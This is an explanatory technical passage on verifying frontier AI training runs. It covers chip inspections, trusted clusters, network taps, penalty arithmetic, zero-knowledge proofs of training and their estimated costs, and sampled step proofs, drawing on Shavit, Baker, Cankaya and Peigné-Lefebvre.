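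0.964ˢ

This falls below 10% at s = 63, so the inspector has to examine about 63 chips a month, or some 770 a year.

Shavit calculates that a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the stock of chips, which has grown quickly. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-center GPUs in 2023.

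The main weakness is the firmware. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, which the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. A state would also have to trust firmware on chips that its rival controls and may have designed. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies, and a government could presumably do better.

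### A cluster that both sides can guard

The retraining has to happen on a machine that protects the developer's secrets and gives the inspector a true answer. Baker and colleagues describe how two parties who distrust each other could share such a "trusted cluster". The inspector supplies the computers, guards them against tampering and operates them. The developer controls the room around them, blocks wired and radio communication, supervises the operators and checks what they take out of the room. Large amounts of data can go in, but only a very small amount, such as "pass" or "fail", can come out.

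Repeating parts of the run on this cluster shows whether the recorded steps give the recorded results. It doesn't by itself show that the developer did the work that the record describes, since a forged record might also be reproducible. Baker and colleagues therefore combine partial re-execution with constraints that a genuine run should satisfy:

- the initial weights and the order of the data come from a verifiably random source;
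- each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data that the model saw most recently;
- the weights change without abrupt jumps;
- the model improves with more training roughly as other models do.

Random ordering is probably the most useful of these constraints, because it prevents a forger from arranging the data to suit a chosen result. As with early commitment, online reinforcement learning is a problem, because the data doesn't exist before the run and can't be shuffled in advance. It is also unclear which combination of constraints would rule out forgery, and researchers have tested them in only a few experiments.

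### Recording the traffic between machines

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya makes harsher assumptions. The prover is a government colluding with all its companies, and the verifier is a rival government that would steal the weights if it could. Neither trusts a complex chip that the other could have altered, so the design records network traffic instead of relying on the AI chips to report on themselves.

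A network tap sits on each link into or out of a group of machines. It copies the passing data, hashes it in small groups of packets, and sends out only the hashes. The tap's logic is fixed, so nobody can reprogram it remotely, and it doesn't interpret the contents of the packets.

The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive the same signal. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap isn't sending anything else. The prover's equipment also retransmits the signal at irregular intervals, in case the tap has hidden information in the timing. The verifier's device then compares the retransmitted signal with the original, in case the prover has changed it.

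The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest describing each part. At any later time, the verifier can choose some of the hashes at random. The prover must then bring the matching data, along with the model and settings, into a sealed auditing environment inside its own facility.

Three small clusters there repeat the computation separately. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and the last belongs to a third party. They have different hardware and software, so a single flaw is less likely to affect all three. If their results agree, a minimal verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it.

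Each side can even run the heavy computation on AI chips it doesn't trust. A small, simple, trusted device passes the inputs to those chips but withholds the prover's claimed result. A compromised chip then can't fake a match, because it doesn't have that result to copy.

If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the recomputed result differs from the recorded one, or the three clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate.

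Cankaya's scheme keeps the commitment and re-execution of a rollup dispute but drops the search for the first error. A rollup challenger knows that the final result is wrong and only has to locate the mistake. Cankaya's verifier picks hashes without knowing whether anything is wrong, so it relies on checking enough of them to find a violation by chance.

The taps also help with the problem of phantom computations, because the hashes come from data that actually crossed a link at a known time, and the developer doesn't produce them alone.

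Training is harder to monitor this way than Cankaya's worked example, a single request to a finished model. Such a request produces little traffic, mostly text, while machines in a training run constantly exchange large arrays of numbers. One option is to draw the monitored boundary around the entire training cluster, so that this exchange stays inside it. The other is to tap the internal links. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing everything from one such tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples.

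Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but nobody has yet built a hard-wired version of the filter that the design uses to remove hidden signals from network traffic. The design also needs cameras or guards to make sure that nobody runs a cable around the taps. Cankaya's target is for the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but the paper is explicitly a draft.

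### How large a penalty would have to be

An inspector who checks samples will sometimes miss a violation, so the system also has to make cheating a bad bet. Both designs assume a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rules only if it can go on appearing to comply. If cheating is worth G, the chance of being caught is p and the penalty is F, the threat deters a party that cares only about the average outcome when

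p × F > G

For cheating worth $1 billion with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than $10 billion.

No AI law comes close to this for most developers. Under the European Union's 3% cap, a $10 billion fine would require a worldwide turnover of more than $333 billion. A company with a turnover of $50 billion faces a fine of at most $1.5 billion, which would deter cheating worth $1 billion only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation wouldn't deter it even if the state caught every case. Reputational damage and lost customers would add to these penalties by amounts that are hard to predict.

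A rollup requires a bond up front so that the penalty can be collected. Locking up a $10 billion bond for a 54-day training run would cost about $74 million at 5% interest, roughly as much as the run itself. That is too expensive, so the penalty has to come afterwards, from someone with the power to impose it.

States could impose much heavier penalties on each other than any regulator can impose on a company. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. The other parties could also stop complying with the agreement, and the cheater would then lose whatever it had gained from it.

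These measures may well cost the cheater more than $10 billion, but they also hurt the states that impose them, and the cheater may doubt that anyone will. If it thinks the chance of a response is 50%, the penalty has to be twice as large, or $20 billion.

Raising the chance of detection is a more dependable way to deter cheating. A 50% chance lowers the necessary penalty to $2 billion, and a 90% chance lowers it to $1.1 billion. When a violation is widespread, relatively few random checks can achieve this. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have a 95% chance of hitting a violation that affects one item in a hundred, however many items there are. A violation confined to a few training steps is much harder to hit.

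### When the ruling comes too late

A rollup keeps users' money in the contract until the challenge window closes, so a successful challenge prevents the theft as well as penalizing it.

A training run has no equivalent of a rejected root, because the weights exist as soon as the last step is finished and a ruling that the run broke the rules doesn't remove them. Shavit points out that people can undetectably copy the weights of a model trained in breach of an agreement and run it on consumer GPUs. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the 810 gigabytes of a 405-billion-parameter model in 11 minutes. By the time a dispute ends, the developer may also have used the model to write software, do research or generate training data for its successor, and deleting the weights wouldn't undo any of that.

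One response is to start checking before the model is finished. If the developer has to commit to its data, code and settings before training, the verifier can examine them for forbidden material while there is still no model to copy. If the developer also has to commit to each checkpoint during the run, the verifier can check a sample of them as they arrive. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, Shavit suggests setting the inspection threshold at a fraction of that limit and sampling chips continuously. A developer caught halfway would have only a half-trained model, which might still be useful but would be less valuable than the finished one.

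The other response is a holding period between training and deployment, which would serve as the challenge window. One of Cankaya's example rules would require a developer to get each model onto an approved list before deploying it, even internally.

The wait need not be long. If Llama 3.1 405B's training had 975,000 steps in 54 days, each step took a little under five seconds. A trusted cluster with 1% as many chips, running at the same speed per chip, could repeat 300 randomly chosen steps in about 40 hours, assuming the developer saved the model's state before each of those steps. Repeating 1% of the whole run on the same cluster would take 54 days, so a verifier who wanted to check that much without a long wait afterward would have to do most of the work during training.

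A holding period also reduces the penalty needed for deterrence, because a developer caught before deployment loses the benefit of cheating as well as paying the fine. The condition becomes

p × F > (1 − p) × G

With a 10% chance of detection, this makes little difference, since the necessary penalty falls only from $10 billion to $9 billion. With a 90% chance, it falls from $1.1 billion to $111 million, a penalty the European Union could already impose on a company with a turnover of about $4 billion.

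This benefit depends on the developer waiting. A company that plans to sell access to its model can't easily do so in secret, so a holding period delays most of its profit. A government that wants the model for its own use can copy it to another site and start immediately. Sending the copy over a tapped link would create hundreds of gigabytes of outgoing traffic, which the developer would have to explain if the verifier selected any of it. However, a copy carried out on a disk would leave no such trace. A holding period is therefore much better suited to regulating companies than to restraining a rival's military.

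Inspection has one advantage over a rollup. A rollup claim becomes final when its challenge window closes, but a verifier can reopen a stored training record years later with better software. Cheaters therefore risk being caught by tests that don't exist yet, which adds to the deterrent even though a late discovery can't take back the model.

### What happens after a failed check

A mismatch between the recorded and recomputed results doesn't show what caused it. A run of this size is expected to have 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, so an audit of 300 steps would find at least one wrong step in an honest record 3% to 26% of the time.

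Cankaya describes the dilemma this creates. Accepting every mismatch as a malfunction gives cheaters an excuse, but if the verifier treats every mismatch as a deliberate breach, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence. Large penalties make such mistakes more expensive. If one honest run in a thousand led to a wrongful $10 billion penalty, the expected cost to every honest developer would be $10 million per run.

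The parties would need to test the system beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like. They would also need to agree on what happens after a failed check. Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe steps, in which the verifier first asks for an explanation, then examines the suspicious part of the record more closely, for example by taking many more samples. This should usually help a great deal, because random faults would stay rare in the larger sample while a systematic violation would keep appearing.

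If doubt remains, the tests can release more information, and more people can examine the evidence directly. The prover's employees would go first, since many already have access. The verifier's staff would read the code only as a last resort, because that would give up the confidentiality the system is meant to protect.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 per GPU-hour, idling 16,384 H100s costs about $790,000 a day, not counting the lost time. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty for an ambiguous finding, so that a cheater can't escape punishment for a series of small violations that are each impossible to prove.

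The prover also needs protection from false alarms. Its secrets pass through the verifier's machines in the auditing environment, where a leak of even a few bits could matter. A dishonest verifier could send one bit of information to the outside by choosing whether to make its machine fail. Cankaya therefore suggests an agreed limit on failures, beyond which the verifier comes under suspicion.

It is less clear what should happen when an investigation runs out of time. On a rollup, a party that misses its deadline loses the dispute. If the holding period ended automatically, a dishonest developer could stall until it was free to use the model, but if the model stayed locked until the verifier was satisfied, a rival state could keep it off the market by never closing the case. Cankaya considers how to conduct an investigation a partly political question and leaves it out of the design.

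## What does it cost to prove neural-network training?

An inspector who repeats parts of a secret run needs a cluster that both sides can guard and an agreed way to handle mismatches. A zero-knowledge proof would remove much of this need, because the inspector would only have to check a short file. But at the overheads researchers usually quote, producing the proof for a $100 million run would cost between $1 trillion and $50 trillion, and even those figures are based on simpler arithmetic than GPUs actually perform.

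### What a proof of one step has to cover

A proof of one training step shows that training on a given batch, starting from the weights behind one commitment, produces the weights behind the next. The developer must prove that every example in the batch belongs to the committed dataset and that the agreed shuffling rule picked it for this step. It must also prove that it correctly computed the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update, including the two extra numbers that Adam keeps for every weight.

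A proof of training is worthless if it omits any step. For example, the backward pass computes the gradients that the optimizer uses to update each weight. If a developer didn't have to prove that pass, it could invent gradients that produced the weights it wanted.

Matrix products account for nearly all the arithmetic in training. When Llama 3.1 405B processes 2,048 tokens, one of its smaller products multiplies a matrix of 2,048 × 16,384 entries by one of 16,384 × 16,384. This takes 550 billion multiplications, and the backward pass adds two more products of the same size. The sumcheck protocol avoids the need for a separate constraint for every multiplication, which would be impractical. The prover commits only to the entries of the three matrices, about 336 million numbers, and proves all the sums together. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, so a large model takes less computation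 to prove per operation than a small one.

Nonlinear functions are a tiny share of the arithmetic but a large share of the proof, because they need lookup tables. An exponential with a 32-bit input would need a table of 4.3 billion rows. Since eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ × eᵇ, the prover can split the input into two 16-bit pieces, look each one up in a table of 65,536 rows, and multiply the results. But a language model needs an exponential for every pair of tokens in every attention head. In *zkLLMPoT*'s benchmarks on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time. Multiplying by the weight matrices took only 4 to 6 seconds of the total 41 to 59.

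Memory is the other limit. Many proof systems need the whole execution trace in memory at once, and they store each value as an element of a large field. Several systems for neural networks use a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, in which each number takes 32 bytes instead of two. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model would grow from 810 gigabytes to about 13 terabytes, not counting intermediate values.

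### From logistic regression to 13 billion parameters

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Their dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second, the main proof took 518 seconds, and separate checks on the data took 3,690 seconds. The proof and checks together took about 4,200 times as long as the training, excluding a preparatory phase that the researchers did not time. The prover could reuse the checks for another model trained on the same data.

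Part of this overhead comes from the change of arithmetic. Even without any proving, training took 11.5 seconds when it used a 128-bit field instead of ordinary decimals.

The researchers chose their method largely to save memory. The prover simulates several parties who compute on secret pieces of the data, commits to what each party saw, and opens a random few of those records for checking. This lets the prover load the computation in parts. Other researchers had run out of memory when they tried a more standard proof system on a linear model with only 2,000 data points.

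Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, moved on to neural networks. They trained an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 10 million parameters, on batches of 64 images. Its only nonlinear function was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A processor does this trivially, but no short equation of additions and multiplications expresses it. For each input z, the prover therefore supplies the absolute value a and a sign s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and proves that

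z = a × (2s − 1) and ReLU(z) = a × s

For z = −3, a is 3 and s is 0, so the equations give −3 and 0. The backward pass uses the same s, because the gradient is unchanged where s is 1 and zero where s is 0. The prover also has to show that s is 0 or 1 and that a is not negative.

Committing to these extra values also frees the prover from following the order of the computation, so it can stack the same operation from many layers and steps and prove them all at once. Proving everything in order took 49 seconds per step on one A100. Combining the layers within a step cut this to 6.2 seconds, and combining 16 or more steps cut it to about 0.84 seconds.

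However, the proofs were slow to check. The verifier took as long as the prover when 16 steps were combined. With 1,024 combined, it still took 0.19 seconds per step, or more than five hours for a run of 100,000 steps.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that uses recursion to update its proof after every training step, so the latest proof covers the whole run so far. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run was.

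Producing the proof is much slower. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step for a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with a batch size of 16. At that batch size, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard test dataset, takes 3,125 steps, so proving it would take about 48 days.

Later papers describe Kaizen's result differently. Several give about 15 minutes per step, and *zkLLMPoT* lists 882 seconds for proving and 218 seconds for commitments. Arun and colleagues cite it as a result for a network with 125 million parameters, but Kaizen's own paper gives 10 million, which is the figure to use. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the network was a simplified, smaller version of VGG-11. They also ran the same task with their own method, in which an auditor repeats the training, and found their method about 220 times as efficient.

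*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) uses recursion to prove the training of a recurrent network, which reads a text piece by piece and applies the same weights at every position. For a model with 12 million parameters, proving took 70 seconds per step. The final proof was 165 kilobytes and took 20 milliseconds to check.

The largest model in this line of work has 13 billion parameters, but the proof covered much less computation than ordinary training. The system described in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a conference in 2026 as VeriLoRA, proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This form of fine-tuning uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the model's weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside some of them. Frozen weights need no gradients of their own and no updates, so the proof skips about a third of the multiplications in a full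 training step and nearly all of the optimizer's computation.

Proving one training step of OPT-13B, with a single example in the batch, took 249 seconds on an A100. Producing the commitments took another 554 seconds, for a total of over 13 minutes. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about nine days on one GPU. Memory use added up to 3.9 terabytes across all the layers, but the system handles them one at a time, so it stayed within the GPU's 80 gigabytes. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

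Most of these systems hide the data and the weights but not the training recipe. The verifier of a zkDL proof knows the network's structure, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps. This helps in checking a claim about compute, because the verifier can calculate the number of operations from the structure and the number of examples. But frontier developers usually keep these details secret, so a proof that exposed them would reveal some of what it was supposed to protect.

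### The proved run is not the GPU's run

The proofs for neural networks described so far cover fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every number as a whole-number multiple of a small fixed unit. zkDL multiplies each value by 65,536 and rounds it, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. The smallest change it can record is about 0.000015, so a weight update of one millionth rounds to zero. The floating-point formats that GPUs use can store much smaller numbers.

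For inference, a developer can often accept the difference between a model and its fixed-point version, because a service could run the fixed-point version and prove that computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the difference is unacceptable for training, where the verifier wants to know whether a particular sequence of GPU operations took place. Each training step builds on the last, so a fixed-point copy of a run would drift from the original and finish with different weights. The hash of those weights would not match the released model's, and the proof would describe a run that did not produce that model.

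The developer could close the gap by doing the real training in integers. The H100 can multiply 8-bit integers and add the results in 32 bits without rounding. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier developer trains entirely this way, although the industry is moving towards formats with fewer bits. A verifier could ask for integer training as a condition of an agreement, but developers would resist if it made their models worse.

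Exact arithmetic matters because the shortcuts depend on it. Freivalds' check, for example, tests whether AB = C by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, A is the single row (1, 1), and the rows of B are (100, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). The exact product is (100.4, 0.4), which the computer rounds to C = (100, 0.4). With r = (1, 1), Br is (100, 0.8), so A(Br) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. But Cr is 100.4, which rounds to 100, so the check rejects C even though the computer rounded the product correctly.

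Sumcheck also rearranges long sums, so it fails for the same reason. The verifier could accept small differences, but choosing the tolerance would be as hard as it is in a dispute over results from two chips. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues published a sumcheck protocol for approximate computations in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think it might eventually cut the work needed to prove floating-point products by a factor of 10 to 100. The approach still lacks commitments that stay secure when the values are only approximately right, and a precise limit on how large an honest rounding error can be.

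Another idea is to rewrite the floating-point numbers as very long integers, which a proof system can multiply exactly. Each operation then takes about 121 times as much computation, because the integers no longer fit in a single field element. Since the integer product is exact but the GPU rounded as it went along, the prover would also have to prove all of that rounding separately.

### The bill for a $100 million run

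Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation it covers. For a run that cost $100 million, that is

$10⁸ × 10⁴ = $10¹²

or $1 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute a higher estimate, 5 × 10⁵, to Baker and colleagues. At that overhead the proof costs $50 trillion, around two-fifths of what the whole world produces in a year.

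Nobody measured either overhead on a large training run, but zkDL's results allow a rough check. A step on 64 images takes about 6 × 10.5 million × 64 operations, or 4 billion, and zkDL proved one in 0.84 seconds, a rate of 4.8 billion operations per second. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so proving them at the same rate would take 7.9 × 10¹⁵ GPU-seconds, or 2.2 trillion GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $4.4 trillion, which is between the other two estimates.

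This is probably too pessimistic for a large model, because sumcheck saves more on large matrices. Recent results for inference are far better. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long to prove the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter model as to compute them. If training had the same overhead, proving a $100 million run would cost $4 billion to $5 billion.

The technology may be heading toward Sable's overhead of 41 times the original computation, but that figure leaves out several kinds of work. Sable covers only the forward pass, isn't zero-knowledge and has no complete recursive stage. A training proof would also have to cover the backward pass, the optimizer and the link to the dataset. Even at that overhead, the developer would need about 670,000 GPUs to finish the proof in the time that 16,384 GPUs took for the training. The training would also have to use fixed-point arithmetic.

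The 10,000-fold minimum no longer holds for inference, and it would be unwise to assume it is permanent for training. A cost of a few billion dollars would be too high for routine regulation, but two governments with a great deal at stake might consider paying it.

### Proving every floating-point operation

A proof of the actual training run has to reproduce the GPU's rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to do this with special-purpose constraint sets inside a zkVM. The most important one covers a multiply-add, in which the GPU multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a 32-bit running total.

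The constraints split each number into its sign, its exponent (which sets the scale) and its significant digits. Checking the product of the digits and the sum of the exponents takes about 30 to 50 constraints. Lining up the result with the running total, adding the two and rounding takes another 40 to 60. The working estimate is 90 constraints per multiply-add, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. Simulating the same operation on the zkVM's ordinary processor would take about 1,000 instructions.

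The product described earlier, which involves 550 billion multiplications, would need about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that one GPU can prove a million constraints per second. At that speed, proving the product would take 50 million GPU-seconds, or about 13,700 GPU-hours, and cost about $27,000. An H100 running at half its peak speed computes the same product in about two milliseconds.

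The calculation for the whole run of Llama 3.1 405B goes as follows. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so:

- 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 2 = 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiply-adds
- 1.9 × 10²⁵ × 90 = 1.71 × 10²⁷ constraints
- 1.71 × 10²⁷ ÷ 10⁶ per second = 1.71 × 10²¹ GPU-seconds
- 1.71 × 10²¹ ÷ 3,600 = 4.75 × 10¹⁷ GPU-hours
- 4.75 × 10¹⁷ × $2 = $9.5 × 10¹⁷

Proving the training run would cost $950 quadrillion, or 9.5 billion times the cost of the run itself. The 16,384 GPUs that trained the model would need about 3.3 billion years to produce the proof.

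The same method gives 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints for a step on 2,048 tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state 5.5 × 10¹⁸, about 25 times as many, but the matrix sizes they list yield the lower number.

The inputs are uncertain, but no plausible correction would make the proof affordable. With 50 to 150 constraints, the total cost ranges from about $530 quadrillion to $1.6 quintillion. The researchers hope that better constraint design could reduce the number to between 30 and 50, but they warn that a million constraints per second may be optimistic for circuits of this kind.

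Recent progress on Ethereum suggests that proving could be faster than assumed. In October, a single GPU proved whole blocks in under 12 seconds each. If a block takes 600 million instructions, the GPU proved at least 50 million instructions per second, each needing at least one constraint. Even if proving became a thousand times faster than assumed and the number of constraints fell to 30, the proof would still cost about $320 trillion.

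The large gap between this result and the fixed-point estimates comes from the matrix products. Sumcheck lets a fixed-point prover avoid proving each multiplication separately, whereas the floating-point prover has to prove every one. Nonlinear functions add little work by comparison. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so one table can list every input to an activation function, and each lookup takes about 15 constraints. Multiply-adds make up more than 99% of the proving work, so the proposed design checks only a random sample of the operations.

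As of June 2026, nobody had proved the backward pass of a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic, even at a small scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to demonstrate this first on a transformer with a million parameters, and they call the demonstration the riskiest item in their research plan. If it turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

Silent hardware errors, which are expected in a run of this size, would also be a problem for a strict proof of every operation. Each error breaks a constraint, so even an honest developer can't produce a valid proof of that step. The developer would have to catch the error and repeat the step before continuing, because an error discovered months later would leave a permanent gap in the proof.

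### Proving the score instead of the training

Proving a claim about the finished model takes far less computation than proving the training run. *zkLLMPoT*, which appeared in October 2026, takes this approach, although it describes its method as a proof of training. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average error when it predicts the next word. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. Finally, the developer runs the committed model on those texts and proves its score.

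The proof covers one forward pass, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, proving took 131 seconds and verification took less than half a second. The 131-second figure is a sum of separate benchmarks for the main operators, some interpolated from other sizes, not a measurement of one complete proof. It also excludes the commitment to the weights, which the developer has to make only once per model. The commitment takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the 13-billion-parameter model. At the same rate, a 405-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 16 hours on one GPU.

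An auditor can use a proved score to check some claims about training. If a developer says that it has adapted a model to medical texts, the auditor can choose medical texts and test the model on them. In published experiments, such adaptation reduced a model's average error on biomedical writing from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference large enough to show clearly in a proved score. The auditor can also test for memorisation, since an unusually low error on a particular document suggests that the model was trained on it. A high error is much weaker evidence that the document was left out, because models don't memorise all of their training data.

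*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids proving the training steps in a different way. The prover shows that the finished model is close to the best possible solution of its training problem. This suits models like logistic regression, which have a single best solution, but neural networks generally have no known optimum to compare the finished model with.

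None of this shows whether a developer crossed a compute threshold. The same weights receive the same score whether the developer used 10²⁴ operations to train them, used 10²⁶ or copied them from a competitor. A very good score might suggest a large run, but better training methods or learning from a stronger model's outputs can produce the same score with much less compute. A developer that wanted to appear below the threshold could also commit to a deliberately weakened version of its model and prove that this version scores badly. To prevent that, the auditor would need separate evidence that the committed weights are the ones the developer uses.

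## Can proofs of randomly chosen steps stand in for a proof of the whole run?

Proving every operation in a frontier training run would cost hundreds of quadrillions of dollars, so a practical proof can cover only a small part of the run. It is hard to choose a part that gives evidence about the rest. Some rollups have a milder version of this problem and let challengers choose what gets proved, producing a validity proof only when someone disputes a claim.

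### Proofs on demand

Li's *Introducing OP Succinct Lite* describes one such design, which Succinct built for rollups that use Optimism's software. A proposer posts a root with a bond, and a challenger has a set time, such as 12 hours, to object and post a bond too. If someone objects, the proposer or anyone willing to help has a further period, such as 24 hours, to supply a validity proof of the root. Nobody pays for proving unless there is an objection. Li puts the cost of proving everything at up to half a cent per transaction.

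A challenge is a demand for a proof, so the challenger doesn't have to locate an error or even show that one exists. Under Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game*, a specification for a similar system, a challenged claim loses automatically if no valid proof arrives in time. The bond discourages people from challenging claims without reason.

In RISC Zero's *Kailua*, anyone who disagrees with a root posts a different one instead of filing a separate challenge. Neither root can become final until a proof shows which, if either, is correct at the first point where they differ. Proposers can publish intermediate commitments to reduce the proving work. In one example, a claim covers 64 blocks and includes a commitment for every eighth block, so a proof has to cover at most eight blocks. RISC Zero estimates that proving a single block costs about $100 and takes under an hour in the worst case.

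*SI-RVP*, a 2026 proposal, narrows the proof much further, to the single disputed instruction. The two sides find that instruction by exchanging private signed messages. RISC Zero also lets a rollup using Kailua require "heart beat" proofs at intervals, even without a dispute.

All of these designs except the heartbeat need someone to object. Optimism's design accepts only one challenge per claim, and Lee and colleagues found that honest challengers can lose money when only one can win. For a secret training run, there may be nobody able to object. An auditor can instead demand proofs of randomly chosen steps, whether or not it suspects anything. This removes the need for a challenger who has repeated the run, but the auditor may pick only steps that were computed honestly and miss the fraud.

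### From commitment to proof

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design of this kind for the pre-training of dense models. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset.

Before training, the developer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. It lists every operation in every layer, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, how the machines exchange data, and how the software picks each batch. The developer keeps the specification private and publishes only its hash, as part of the opening commitment. The auditor also commits to a secret random seed that will later determine which positions to check.

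At every training step, the GPUs hash six arrays in each layer: the layer's input, its output, and four arrays from the attention calculation. The resulting hash roots go into the public chain of commitments. A network tap, or a network card that signs its own records, separately hashes the traffic between servers.

The auditor reveals the seed only after signing the end of the chain, so the developer can't train honestly at the selected positions and cheat everywhere else. The auditor's own commitment stops it from choosing positions after seeing the record.

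The developer then reloads the weights for each selected step, repeats the computation on its GPUs and passes the results to a zkVM as private inputs. The zkVM runs a short public program that checks the results without repeating the training, and produces a proof that the checks passed.

Suppose the seed selects one number in the output of a matrix multiplication. The developer supplies the row of inputs and the column of weights that produced it, the number itself, the value after the activation function, and the part of the network message that carried that value to the next server. The program checks that:

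- the row, the column and both results belong to the roots published during training;
- multiplying and adding the row and column in the declared order gives exactly the stated number, to the last bit;
- the lookup table for the activation function gives the stated value;
- the same value appears at the right place in the message that the network recorder hashed.

Without the first check, the developer could invent a row and a column that happened to give the right answer. Rollups have the same rule. Optimism's *ZK Fault Proof VM* requires the program to tie every private input to a public value, and rates any failure to do so as critical because a prover could use it to get a fraudulent root accepted.

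The commitments also link the separate checks. The root of one layer's output must equal the root of the next layer's input, and the weights after a step must follow from the weights before it and the gradient. The zkVM proves each layer separately and merges the proofs into one of about 200 kilobytes, which the auditor can check on a laptop in milliseconds. The auditor learns the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but nothing about the data or weights.

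Any step might be drawn, so the developer must be able to reproduce all of them. The design stores the weights from only the latest 100 steps, which take about eight minutes in a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. If the auditor reveals the seed only at the end of the run, the developer must have kept everything or saved enough checkpoints and settings to recreate any step exactly. Alternatively, the auditor can divide the run into windows, each with its own seed, and reveal each seed before the developer deletes that window's data. A developer who can't produce a selected step fails the audit. The auditor must not draw a replacement, because a cheating developer could then delete the steps it didn't want to show.

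### Three kinds of proof and a running total

The first proof, called the genesis proof, covers a single training step from the initial weights. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them and proves the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the initial commitment without this proof as merely "a signed declaration of intent". The genesis proof shows that the developer has hardware and software that can carry out the specification, but not what happens afterwards.

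Step proofs cover the rest of the run as just described. The auditor can request a proof of anything from a single operation to all the layers of a step.

The last kind, an ex-ante attestation, is a promise that the developer makes before training and that each step proof then checks. It might concern the number of operations, the absence of a reinforcement-learning phase, or the content of the data. For compute, each proof carries a running total:

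F(t) = F(t − 1) + F(step), with F(t) ≤ F(max)

Here F(step) is the number of operations the specification implies for one step, about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ for Llama 3.1 405B with batches of 16 million tokens. If the developer had promised to stay below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the running total would have passed it after about 257,000 of the run's 975,000 steps. The developer could not have produced a valid proof for any step after that.

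A running total of operations carried from one proof to the next requires a proof of every step. An auditor who only samples steps has to calculate the total from a step's position in the chain. This is simple for a dense model with a fixed batch size, because every step takes the same number of operations. Either way, the total covers only the steps the developer declared, and finding undeclared ones requires other evidence.

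For a claim about data, the auditor draws random documents from the committed dataset, and the zkVM proves how a public classifier labelled them. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin of error. With n documents and a 1% chance of being wrong, the margin is

√(ln 100 ÷ 2n)

which is about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 documents. If the classifier flags 0.5% of the sample, the auditor can be 99% confident that it would flag no more than about 2% of the whole dataset. The developer could still have disguised forbidden material so that the classifier doesn't recognise it.

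### The estimated cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. Some of the individual figures are much better supported than others.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the run bitwise reproducible | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on eight GPUs with a 7-billion-parameter model, then scaled up |
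| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Target for an improved routine |
| Storing recent weights | About $50,000 a year | Estimated |
| Genesis proof | About $1,000 | Calculated from assumed proving speed |
| Step proofs | About $326,000 | Calculated from assumed proving speed |

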